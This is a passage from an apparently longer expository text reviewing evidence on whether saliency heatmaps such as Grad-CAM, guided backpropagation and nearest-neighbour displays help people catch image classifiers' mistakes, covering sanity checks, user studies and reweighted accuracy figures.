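In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether common heatmaps depend on what the classifier has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back until all the weights were random. A heatmap that shows what the network learned should change when this is done. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on unseen images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

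Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. This failure is hard to spot by eye because a bird's outline looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

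Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients as the photograph fades in from a blank image. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, its map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, still showed the bird's shape. But the positive and negative values had changed so much that their correlation with the original map was about zero. Someone looking only at the intensity of the colours would have missed the change.

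Even Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than it sounds. One measure Adebayo and colleagues used, SSIM, compares the structure of two images patch by patch. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for an ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Later researchers showed that a method can fail these tests for reasons other than ignoring the classifier. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed on this task because its maps marked the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network.

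Binder and colleagues add that randomising only the upper layers should leave part of a good map unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, changes to the upper layers can't make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map will leave it blank before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers also carry information around the randomised part. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, so similar explanations were to be expected too.

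A method can also pass without being informative. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and the similarity is usually very low. A heatmap method that ignored the photograph and the network and drew random dots would therefore do extremely well. Binder and colleagues think this partly explains the good results of plain gradients, which are noisy. When they covered the regions that each method marked as important and measured the fall in the score, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients.

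Perturbation methods pass for a less worrying reason. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out that they rely only on the classifier's scores, which random weights ruin.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Noise would also produce low similarity after randomisation, so *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) is wrong to take low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

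A stricter test would compare the map with the correct one, but for ordinary photographs nobody knows the correct map. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as a substitute. Over 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation. A correlation of 0.254 is low enough that Grad-CAM and occlusion must often differ on which regions mattered most. The evidence supports the claim that a Grad-CAM map depends on the classifier, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the red area is what the classifier used.

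### Wrong labels with sensible maps

Even a perfectly accurate map might not reveal a mistake. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a malamute "Siberian husky". The two breeds have similar heads, so the map for "Siberian husky" covers the dog's head, as it would if the dog were a husky. A user who checks that the red area is on the dog will accept the label in both cases.

The mistake lies in how the network used the evidence, and the map shows only where that evidence was. The network may have relied on the dog's eyes, its markings or the shape of its ears, and a coarse red patch over the head is consistent with all of these. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this problem with an example in which Grad-CAM easily locates a cat, but the map doesn't make clear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular.

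A heatmap often highlights the right object even when the predicted label is wrong. Kim and colleagues trained a network to recognise 200 species of birds and computed Grad-CAM maps for all the test photographs. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the hottest point was on the bird for 92% of the correct predictions and 83% of the wrong ones.

A user who rejected every prediction whose hottest point misses the bird would do worse than someone who accepted everything. The network was right 81% of the time, so out of 100 predictions this user would reject about six right ones and three wrong ones. With the corresponding figures for ImageNet, the user would reject about four of each, so rejecting them would make little difference. The threshold rule based on the confidence score gained about seven percentage points on ImageNet, but with a different network.

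Selvaraju and colleagues looked at photographs that VGG-16 had mislabelled and concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". This helps researchers understand a network's failures, but a map that makes a wrong label look reasonable can lead someone to accept it.

Heatmaps are more likely to expose an error when the network has relied on the background, as in the flower example. Such an error can be a sign that the network relies on the background in many of its predictions, which matters when judging the classifier as a whole.

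### What people made of the maps

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones by looking at the maps. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, covering four kinds of explanation. The participants generally knew little about machine learning. The researchers hid the names of the labels so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about birds or household objects.

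Participants shown Grad-CAM maps each saw ten photographs, five that the classifier had labeled correctly and five that it had labeled wrongly. Some saw one map per photograph and judged the prediction on a four-point scale. Others saw four maps, each for a different label, and picked both the correct label and the one they thought the classifier had chosen. These maps were for the classifier's four highest-scoring labels when it was right, and for its top three and the correct label when it was wrong. The table gives the Grad-CAM results.

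| What participants did | Photographs | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the prediction correct (one map) | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct label (four maps) | Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| | ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the classifier's choice (four maps) | Birds | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| | ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |

With one map, participants accepted 72% of the correct predictions for birds and 67% of the wrong ones. Since half of the predictions were wrong, they made the right decision 52.6% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. In another version, they also saw three example photographs of the predicted species. This raised their accuracy to 60%, mostly because they accepted more of the correct predictions. They still accepted 63% of the wrong ones.

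The higher figure of 71.2% in the four-map task applies only when the classifier was right, so the correct label was also the classifier's choice. When the classifier was wrong, participants picked the correct label 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although 53.6% could still identify the classifier's choice. They seem to have been fairly good at seeing which label the classifier favoured but almost unable to see whether it was right. Users can already read the favoured label on the display.

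These results don't show that heatmaps made people more willing to accept predictions. Kim and colleagues speak of confirmation bias, but no group judged the same predictions without an explanation, and people may tend to answer "correct" even without one. The researchers left out such a group because, with the labels hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging. Hiding the labels also makes the task unlike ordinary use, where someone who sees the word "malamute" can check whether the marked region looks like a malamute's head.

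*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. The criticism concerns HIVE's use with prototype methods, which compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It applies less to the four-map task with Grad-CAM, where each answer was either right or wrong.

### Highlights that match human logic

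People do react when highlights suggest that a classifier relied on the wrong part of an image. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, asked 60 students to review 40 photographs that a simulated classifier had labelled "cat" or "dog". One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlights on distinctive features, such as eyes, ears and snouts. A third saw highlights on the background or on nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew all the highlights by hand and kept only those that people in a preliminary study had judged clearly good or clearly bad. Within each group, the classifier was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for the others.

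Afterwards, the students predicted whether the classifier would label 50 new photographs correctly and then estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen poorly placed highlights underestimated its accuracy. Those who had seen well-placed highlights gave about the same estimates as those who had seen none.

This supports the claim that users can see when the highlighted regions make little sense. It is weaker evidence about whether they would reject the predictions that are wrong. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students knew which labels were wrong without any highlights, and Nourani and colleagues measured the students' opinion of the classifier's overall accuracy.

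The placement of the highlights was also unrelated to whether a label was correct. Students in the third group saw strange highlights on both right and wrong predictions, and became too pessimistic about a classifier that was as accurate as the others. If real users respond the same way, a strange map could lead them to reject a correct label. Nourani and colleagues point out that a classifier can make good use of regions that mean little to a person.

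### Strength of evidence and the colour scale

Before displaying a heatmap, software usually rescales its values to fill the whole range of colours. In the 2×2 example, the largest value is 3, so 3 becomes full red. If the values in both channels had been a tenth as large and the weights the same, the map would have contained 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 3 and 1, but it would have looked identical after rescaling.

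Rescaling can make very weak evidence look important. Selvaraju and colleagues also propose maps of the regions that count against a label, which they compute by reversing the sign of the gradients. For "lorikeet", this gives weights of −0.5 and 0.2, and the only positive value on the map is 0.2, in the bottom right. After rescaling, that 0.2 would be as red as the 3 on the ordinary map. The top right, where most of the beak is, would still be blank because the evidence for and against the label cancels out there.

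A label can have a clear, well-placed map even when its score is practically zero, so users can't infer a high score from a convincing map. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog to mislead VGG-16. The network then gave "airliner" a score above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$, yet the map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such attacks.

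Skipping the rescaling would preserve some of this information. In a test of how well maps locate objects, Selvaraju and colleagues rejected a label if the highest value on its map was below a threshold. Someone who sees only the rescaled map can't apply this threshold. But even the original values aren't a confidence score, because they concern one label's logit, and the score depends on how far that logit exceeds the others.

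Rescaling may also help explain the HIVE results. Kim and colleagues rescaled each map separately in the one-map task, but rescaled the maps together in the four-map task, which preserved the differences in intensity between them. Participants in the four-map task may therefore have identified the classifier's choice by looking for the strongest map.

However, judging strength by eye is difficult. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a classifier that adds up the values in each label's heatmap and predicts the label with the highest total. To identify its choice, participants only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue, which would have been trivial if the totals had been printed beside the four maps. For birds, they identified its choice 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

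### Maps for the runner-up and for the difference between labels

The user could also see a map for the second-highest label. In the 2×2 example, suppose the channel weights for "bee eater" are 0.1 for plumage and 0.4 for the beak. Its map is then

$$0.1\,A^1 + 0.4\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 2.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its hottest cell is the top right, which was blank on the map for "lorikeet". A user who sees both maps learns that the beak is the main evidence for "bee eater" and can take a closer look at it.

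This works well here because the maps for the two labels highlight different parts of the bird. For a husky and a malamute, both maps would probably highlight the head. The supplementary material for *HIVE* suggests that such overlap is common. When the bird classifier was wrong, the hottest point was on the bird in 83% of the maps for the predicted label and 80% of the maps for the runner-up.

Subtracting one map from the other removes what they have in common. Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, so a program can apply it to the difference between two logits. For lorikeet minus bee eater, the weights are 0.4 and −0.6, which gives

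$$0.4\,A^1 - 0.6\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -2.2 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the program keeps the negative values and colours them differently, the user sees that the left side favours "lorikeet" and the right side favours "bee eater". This difference sets the ratio between the two scores, so the map shows roughly which regions give the top label its lead. For the dog, fur that counts equally for both breeds would disappear from the map, but the eyes might remain.

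A difference map is probably the best way to handle similar labels, but it helps only if the user knows how the two breeds' eyes differ. It also leaves out every other label, so it can mislead when neither of the top two is correct. And if the software rescales the map, a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 0.96 can look equally strong, so the user still needs the scores.

The available experiments give only indirect evidence about how people would use such maps. The four-map task in HIVE included the map for the runner-up class, and participants did no better than chance for birds when the classifier was wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues tested an easier case, in which each photograph contained exactly two kinds of object. They showed 43 online workers a map for one of the objects and asked which one it depicted. The workers answered correctly 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided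 backpropagation. The task would probably be even harder with two breeds of dog.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with an earlier contrastive method called c-MWP. For predicted objects that weren't in the photograph, c-MWP highlighted arbitrary regions, while the Grad-CAM maps seemed more reasonable. They count this in Grad-CAM's favour. Someone trying to catch wrong labels might prefer c-MWP's maps, since a highlighted region that looks wrong could alert them to the mistake.

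### What trust ratings leave open

Researchers often ask people whether they find a heatmap convincing. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, put this question to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students saw plain gradient maps, not Grad-CAM, for 20 images from two collections, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

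Each image had maps from three networks. The researchers had trained one in the ordinary way and another on images altered to mislead it, a technique called adversarial training. The third combined adversarial training with a step that blurs the values in one of its early layers. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it was sufficient for understanding the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

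| Network | Sufficiency rating | Trust rating | Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to maps from the ordinary network, which was the most accurate. The other two networks made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images, but their maps were cleaner and followed the objects more closely. Students described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy, and 58% chose the maps from the network with blurring as the easiest to understand.

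The higher ratings may be reasonable in one respect, because the adversarially trained network was right on 54.3% of deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images and the ordinary one on only 4.8%. But the students were rating individual classifications and didn't know which network had produced which map. Bhusal and colleagues report average ratings for each network, which can't show whether the students trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones.

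People can also value explanations that do little for their decisions. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the one they had just used. On average, they wanted accuracy to be 6.2 percentage points higher for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9 points higher for high-risk uses, such as autonomous driving. After finishing the one-map task with ImageNet photographs, participants rated their understanding of Grad-CAM at an average of 3.9, where 4 meant "good". The average fell to 3.0, or "fair", once they learned how many of their answers had been right.

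## The direct comparison on everyday objects and dog breeds

Someone judging an ordinary prediction can see the label and often a confidence score. A heatmap then has to improve on decisions made with the score alone. In a 2021 experiment on ImageNet photographs and dog breeds, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether heatmaps do this.

An earlier experiment had given some reason to doubt that heatmaps help. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had 1,058 online workers guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Workers without help were off by 10.0 years on average, and those who saw a neural network's guess were off by 8.4. Workers who also saw a heatmap were off by 8.0 years if it came from that network, 8.5 if it came from another network trained on misleading backgrounds, and 8.7 if the highlights were random. None of the three heatmap groups differed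 significantly from the group that saw only the guess. Another group, shown a range of ages that was wider when the network was less certain, was also off by 8.0 years. But participants in this experiment did not have to accept or reject a label.

### Five displays and 450 images

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 320 lay users online, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of 120 breeds. The classifier was ResNet-34 in both cases. Each person used only one of five displays, which gave each display 30 to 35 users per collection:

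- The score-only display showed the predicted label and its confidence score.
- The Grad-CAM display added a Grad-CAM heatmap.
- The extremal perturbation display added a map of the pixels that best preserve the label's score. The program searches for the best 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the photograph and adds up the four results.
- The classifier-independent display added a heatmap from PoolNet, a separate network that marks whichever object stands out. PoolNet has no access to ResNet-34 or its prediction.
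- The nearest-neighbour display added the three nearest training images of the predicted class.

Every heatmap user therefore also saw the score, so the experiment can't show how well people would do with a heatmap alone.

After five practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 40 predictions without feedback. Ten of these were attention checks with obvious answers. Nguyen and colleagues kept only participants who got all ten right on ImageNet, or at least eight on the dog breeds, and analysed their other 30 answers.

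Those answers covered 450 images per collection: 150 correctly labeled natural photographs, 150 mislabeled natural photographs, and 150 mislabeled adversarial images. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label could expect to be right 67% of the time.

| Display | ImageNet, average accuracy per user | Stanford Dogs, average accuracy per user |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
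| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Score and classifier-independent heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Score and three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, adding Grad-CAM to the confidence score raised users' accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues compared the displays with Mann-Whitney U tests, which check whether users in one group tend to rank higher in accuracy than users in another. Users shown neighbours did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the classifier-independent heatmap (p < 0.035). The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, and the paper lists no significant difference between neighbours and the score alone.

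On dog breeds, people who saw neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score or the classifier-independent heatmap (p < 0.024). No other differences were significant. Every group scored below the 67% that a person would get by rejecting every prediction.

The classifier-independent heatmap is a useful control. If Grad-CAM had helped people by showing what this classifier used, they should have done better with it than with the control. They didn't clearly do better on either collection.

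### Why the score was a poor guide to these photographs

Nguyen and colleagues chose the natural photographs to cover three levels of difficulty, based on the classifier's confidence score. A photograph is easy if a correct label has a high score or a wrong label has a low one, so that following the score leads to the right decision. It is hard if following the score leads to the wrong decision, and medium if the score is near one half. They used 50 photographs for each combination of difficulty and correctness, although some combinations are far rarer than others in ImageNet.

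The table shows the results of applying a threshold of 0.60 to each group, along with people's accuracy with three of the displays. The frequencies come from the appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*.

| Photographs | Score | Decision at a threshold of 0.60 | Share of experiment's natural photographs | Share in ImageNet | Score only | Grad-CAM | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
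| Easy, label correct | 0.8 to 1 | Accept (right) | 16.7% | 67.8% | 92.2% | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Easy, label wrong | Below 0.3 | Reject (right) | 16.7% | 7.4% | 78.6% | 77.6% | 88.6% |
| Medium, label correct | 0.4 to 0.6 | Reject (wrong) | 16.7% | 7.9% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 86.8% |
| Medium, label wrong | 0.4 to 0.6 | Reject (right) | 16.7% | 9.4% | 59.2% | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Hard, label correct | Below 0.3 | Reject (wrong) | 16.7% | 2.0% | 75.5% | 78.8% | 83.9% |
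| Hard, label wrong | 0.8 to 1 | Accept (wrong) | 16.7% | 5.5% | 43.2% | 40.2% | 44.8% |

The threshold rule makes the right decision on all 100 easy photographs and none of the 100 hard ones. It rejects all 100 medium photographs, which is right for 50 of them. That makes 150 right decisions out of 300, or 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A threshold of 0.40 would accept all the medium photographs and also score 50%. A threshold between the two could do slightly better or worse, depending on the medium photographs' scores.

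People who saw only the score were right about 73% of these natural photographs, so they weren't simply following it. On the hard photographs, where following the score always leads to the wrong decision, they were still right 60% of the time because they could recognise many of the objects themselves. With dogs, they were right about only 45% of the hard photographs and 58% of the natural photographs overall.

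This design is good for finding out what people can do when the score is misleading, but poor for estimating how useful the score is in practice, because a third of the photographs have misleading scores, compared with about 7.5% in ImageNet.

### Results at natural frequencies

To estimate how people would do on ordinary photographs, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the accuracy in each group by how common that group is. For people with only the score on ImageNet, in the order of the table, this gives

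$$0.678(92.2) + 0.074(78.6) + 0.079(88.8) + 0.094(59.2) + 0.020(75.5) + 0.055(43.2) \approx 84.8$$

Doing the same for the other displays produces a very different picture from the averages per user.

| Method | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only baseline, as published | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| Score only | 84.8% | 76.5% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 88.8% | 79.8% |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 88.0% | 76.0% |
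| Score and classifier-independent heatmap | 86.9% | 75.0% |
| Score and three nearest neighbours | 88.2% | 82.9% |

On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence score were 84.79% accurate and Grad-CAM users were 88.77% accurate, both above the published AI-only baseline of 80.79%. On dog breeds, people who saw the score or any heatmap fell below the baseline of 81.14%. Only people who saw neighbours beat it, even though neighbour users had been among the least accurate on the balanced set.

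These comparisons with the baseline are inexact because the AI-only figure for ImageNet covers about 50,000 photographs, whereas the estimates for people cover only the 38,523 in the six groups. The groups leave out photographs with scores from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, on which the threshold rule makes more mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the missing photographs are too few to matter, but leaving them out raises the baseline. On the six groups alone, a threshold of 0.60 is right for 67.8% + 7.4% + 9.4% of the photographs, or about 84.5%. People with only the score would then have almost no advantage over the rule, while Grad-CAM users would still be about four points ahead.

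The baseline for dogs also rises. The six groups contain 4,538 of the roughly 6,000 photographs, and a confidence threshold of 0.40 gives the right answer for 84.6% of those 4,538. No display was as accurate, including the neighbours display at 82.9%.

### Where Grad-CAM's four points came from

Almost all of Grad-CAM's 4.0-point advantage over the score alone on ImageNet comes from the easy photographs with correct labels. Grad-CAM users accepted the label on 98.0% of these photographs, and score-only users on 92.2%. They make up 67.8% of ImageNet, so this difference accounts for 3.9 of the 4.0 points. On wrong labels, Grad-CAM users did slightly worse overall than score-only users.

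Each of those two percentages comes from about 100 decisions, of which roughly two were mistaken rejections with Grad-CAM and eight without it. The significance tests apply to the averages per user, not to these reweighted estimates. A difference of six decisions seems a weak basis for saying that heatmaps add four points.

All of the photographs in this group also have scores of at least 0.8. Suppose a program accepted every label with a score that high and people judged only the rest. Based on the accuracies in the table, this arrangement would be right for 87.7% of the photographs if people saw only the score, 87.9% if they also saw Grad-CAM, and 88.0% if they also saw neighbours. The program would make some mistakes on the hard photographs with wrong labels, but the heatmap's advantage would nearly disappear.

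The results for neighbours on the dogs were similar. Users shown neighbours accepted 97.5% of the easy, correct labels, compared with 86.7% for users shown the score alone. But they rejected only 33% of all wrong labels on natural dog photographs, compared with 42% for the score alone. Like Clara, they gain from accepting more labels when the classifier is usually right, and that gain is enough to move neighbours from near the bottom of one table to the top of the other.

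### Adversarial birds and dogs

To make the adversarial images, Nguyen and colleagues changed the brightness of each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels until ResNet-34 mislabeled the image. They needed an attack this strong because saving the image as a JPEG file undid most weaker attacks.

On adversarial ImageNet images, people who saw nearest neighbours were right 75.07% of the time, about four points more than people who saw only the confidence score. The classifier labelled one of these images, a bee eater, "lorikeet". Grad-CAM highlighted part of the bird, which seemed to support the label, but the three real lorikeets shown as nearest neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked.

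On adversarial dog images, the score alone worked best. Since a third of the test images were adversarial, the published averages imply an accuracy of about 68% for the score alone, 67% with the classifier-independent heatmap, 65% with Grad-CAM, and 58% to 59% with extremal perturbation or neighbours. The neighbours often belonged to a breed almost identical to the right one. For example, the neighbours shown for a collie labelled "Shetland sheepdog" were three small, long-haired dogs that a lay user could easily take for the same breed. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation highlighted the collie's face, which doesn't distinguish it from a Shetland sheepdog.

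Nguyen and colleagues count the AI alone as 0% accurate on adversarial images because all of its labels are wrong and this baseline accepts every label. They also sorted these images into easy, medium and hard groups, apparently by the same ranges of scores. If so, a threshold of 0.60 would correctly reject the easy and medium images, which make up two thirds of the total. People who saw only the score would then have been a few percentage points more accurate than this threshold on ImageNet and about as accurate on the dog images.

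### A better-placed heatmap is not necessarily more useful

Researchers often evaluate heatmaps without involving users. They take photographs in which someone has drawn a box around the labelled object and check whether the heatmap falls inside it. Nguyen and colleagues tested three such measures:

- The pointing game counts a map as correct if its hottest point is inside the box.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area shared by the box and the highlighted region by the total area they cover. If the region covers 40 squares, the box covers 50 and they share 30, the total is 60 and the IoU is 0.5.
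- Weakly supervised localisation draws a new box around the highlighted region and counts the map as correct if the two boxes have an IoU above 0.5.

They compared these scores with people's accuracy on the 150 correctly labelled natural photographs from each collection. The correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 respectively for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for extremal perturbation on ImageNet and for both methods on the dogs. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap largely missed the object.

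A weak correlation was likely anyway, because only about two people judged each photograph with each display. The measured accuracy for each photograph could therefore take few values other than 0%, 50% and 100%, and chance had a large effect on it. Still, these results give designers little reason to expect that choosing a heatmap method for its localisation score will improve users' decisions. The localisation measures also apply only to correct labels, because an object that isn't in the photograph has no box, but users most need help with incorrect labels.

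### Eleven experts

Lay users might not know how to read a heatmap, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used neighbours.

These figures are close to the lay users' results, so expertise doesn't seem to help people get much more from the heatmaps. But the sample was too small to be conclusive, with five experts answering 30 questions each, and none of them saw the confidence score alone.

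### Showing which parts match

A training image shows what the predicted class looks like, but the user has to find the relevant similarities. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, added coloured boxes to mark them. Their classifiers find the 50 training images most similar to the photograph, then re-rank them by comparing small patches, such as two birds' heads. The most common label among the top 20 becomes the prediction. The user sees up to five training images of the predicted class, with boxes around the five pairs of patches that counted in the comparison.

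The researchers tested two classifiers of this kind, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which match patches differently. Other users saw the same classifiers' training images without the boxes. One group used an ordinary ResNet-50 with only its score, and another used a classifier that picks its neighbours by overall similarity. About 60 users saw each display for each collection, and half of the predictions were wrong.

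| Display | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, score only | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| Ordinary neighbours | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr without boxes | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 78.87% | 67.64% |
| CHM-Corr without boxes | 77.56% | 65.72% |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 77.23% | 69.72% |

On ImageNet, people shown only the score were the most accurate. This may not contradict the earlier success of neighbours, because the classifiers made different mistakes on different photographs, and ResNet-50's may have been easier to spot. The score shown with the neighbour-based classifiers was also calculated differently, as the share of the best 20 training images that had the predicted label.

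Comparing the displays with and without boxes is fairer because both use the same classifier. The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet, but on birds they significantly raised accuracy, by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr. CHM-Corr users rejected 53% of the wrong bird labels, compared with 33% for users of ordinary neighbours. A heatmap-like highlight may therefore help when boxes tie it to a specific part of a known example, even where the highlight alone does not.

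Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also tried letting the computer accept high-scoring predictions and leaving the rest to people. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 86.1% for the computer alone to 88.6% with ResNet-50 and its score, and from 85.4% to 87.9% with CHM-Corr and its boxes. Both gains were 2.5 points, so the explanation brought no extra benefit. On birds, the gains were 0.1 points with ResNet-50 and 0.8 points with CHM-Corr.

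### Examples of the rival labels

Users can't see that another species fits better if every neighbour they are shown comes from the predicted species. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual five examples of the predicted species with one example from each of the five most probable species. For a tern labelled "Caspian tern", the user could now compare it with similar species instead of only with Caspian terns.

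Sixty lay users judged 30 bird photographs each. Of these users, 33 saw the old display and 27 saw the new one. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers left out the classes' confidence scores, but its sample screens show the predicted label's score, so users probably saw it.

| Examples shown | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
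| One from each of five species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

The new display more than doubled the share of wrong labels that people rejected. Average accuracy rose by ten points, partly because 53% of the predictions in the old group were wrong, compared with 50% in the new one. If both groups had seen equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the gain would have been about eight points, which is still large. People were clearly better at telling right labels from wrong ones with the new display.

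If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates on an ordinary mix of photographs, they would be right 83% of the time with the old display and 76% with the new one. Accepting every label would make them right 88.6% of the time, since the classifier was right about that share of all the test photographs. Users of the new display reject too many correct labels to gain accuracy, but the display would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong label were much more harmful than rejecting a correct one.

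### Heatmaps added to named features

A more recent study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), compared heatmaps with a different kind of explanation. It used a network that first estimates whether an image has certain named features, called concepts, and then predicts a label from those estimates. For skin conditions, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale". Users could see the estimates, change them with sliders and watch the predicted label update.

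Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images, and six of the twelve saw heatmaps with the images. The group with heatmaps was right 81.7% of the time and the group without them 75.0%. This is a difference of four diagnoses out of 60 per group, and it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). The heatmaps also didn't significantly change how often the experts agreed with the model, which classified seven of the ten images correctly.

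In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a network that read the cards from pictures. With an accurate network, players who had concepts, sliders and heatmaps chose the best move 83% of the time, while those without heatmaps did so 84% to 87% of the time, depending on whether they used the sliders. With a less accurate network, the figures were 84% to 87% with heatmaps and 76% to 84% without. Heatmaps may have helped people notice the weaker network's misreadings, since a player can check a highlighted card at a glance, but each group had only 13 people.

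## Judging the classifier as a whole

A company deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know which image features the classifier relies on and which pictures it will get wrong. Heatmaps may be more useful for this than for deciding whether to accept a single label, because reliance on the wrong features can be barely noticeable in one map but obvious across ten.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

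The best-known example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

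A confidence score can't reveal whether a classifier is relying on the background. A score of 0.98 for "wolf" could come from the snow or from the shape of the muzzle. Measuring accuracy or calibration doesn't help either if the wolves in the test photographs also stand in snow. The classifier would seem excellent until it was given a photograph of a husky in snow. A heatmap that colours the snow red and the animal blue would show that the classifier is relying on the snow.

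Ribeiro and colleagues made their maps with LIME, a perturbation method that fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. They tested the maps on 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students first saw ten photographs with the predicted labels. Eight labels were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same photographs with heatmaps and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

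No control group looked at the photographs twice without heatmaps, so some students might have thought of the snow anyway on a second look, as 12 had on the first. No one judged a sound classifier either, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps helped students recognise a bad classifier or just made them more suspicious. The researchers had also made the fault unusually obvious.

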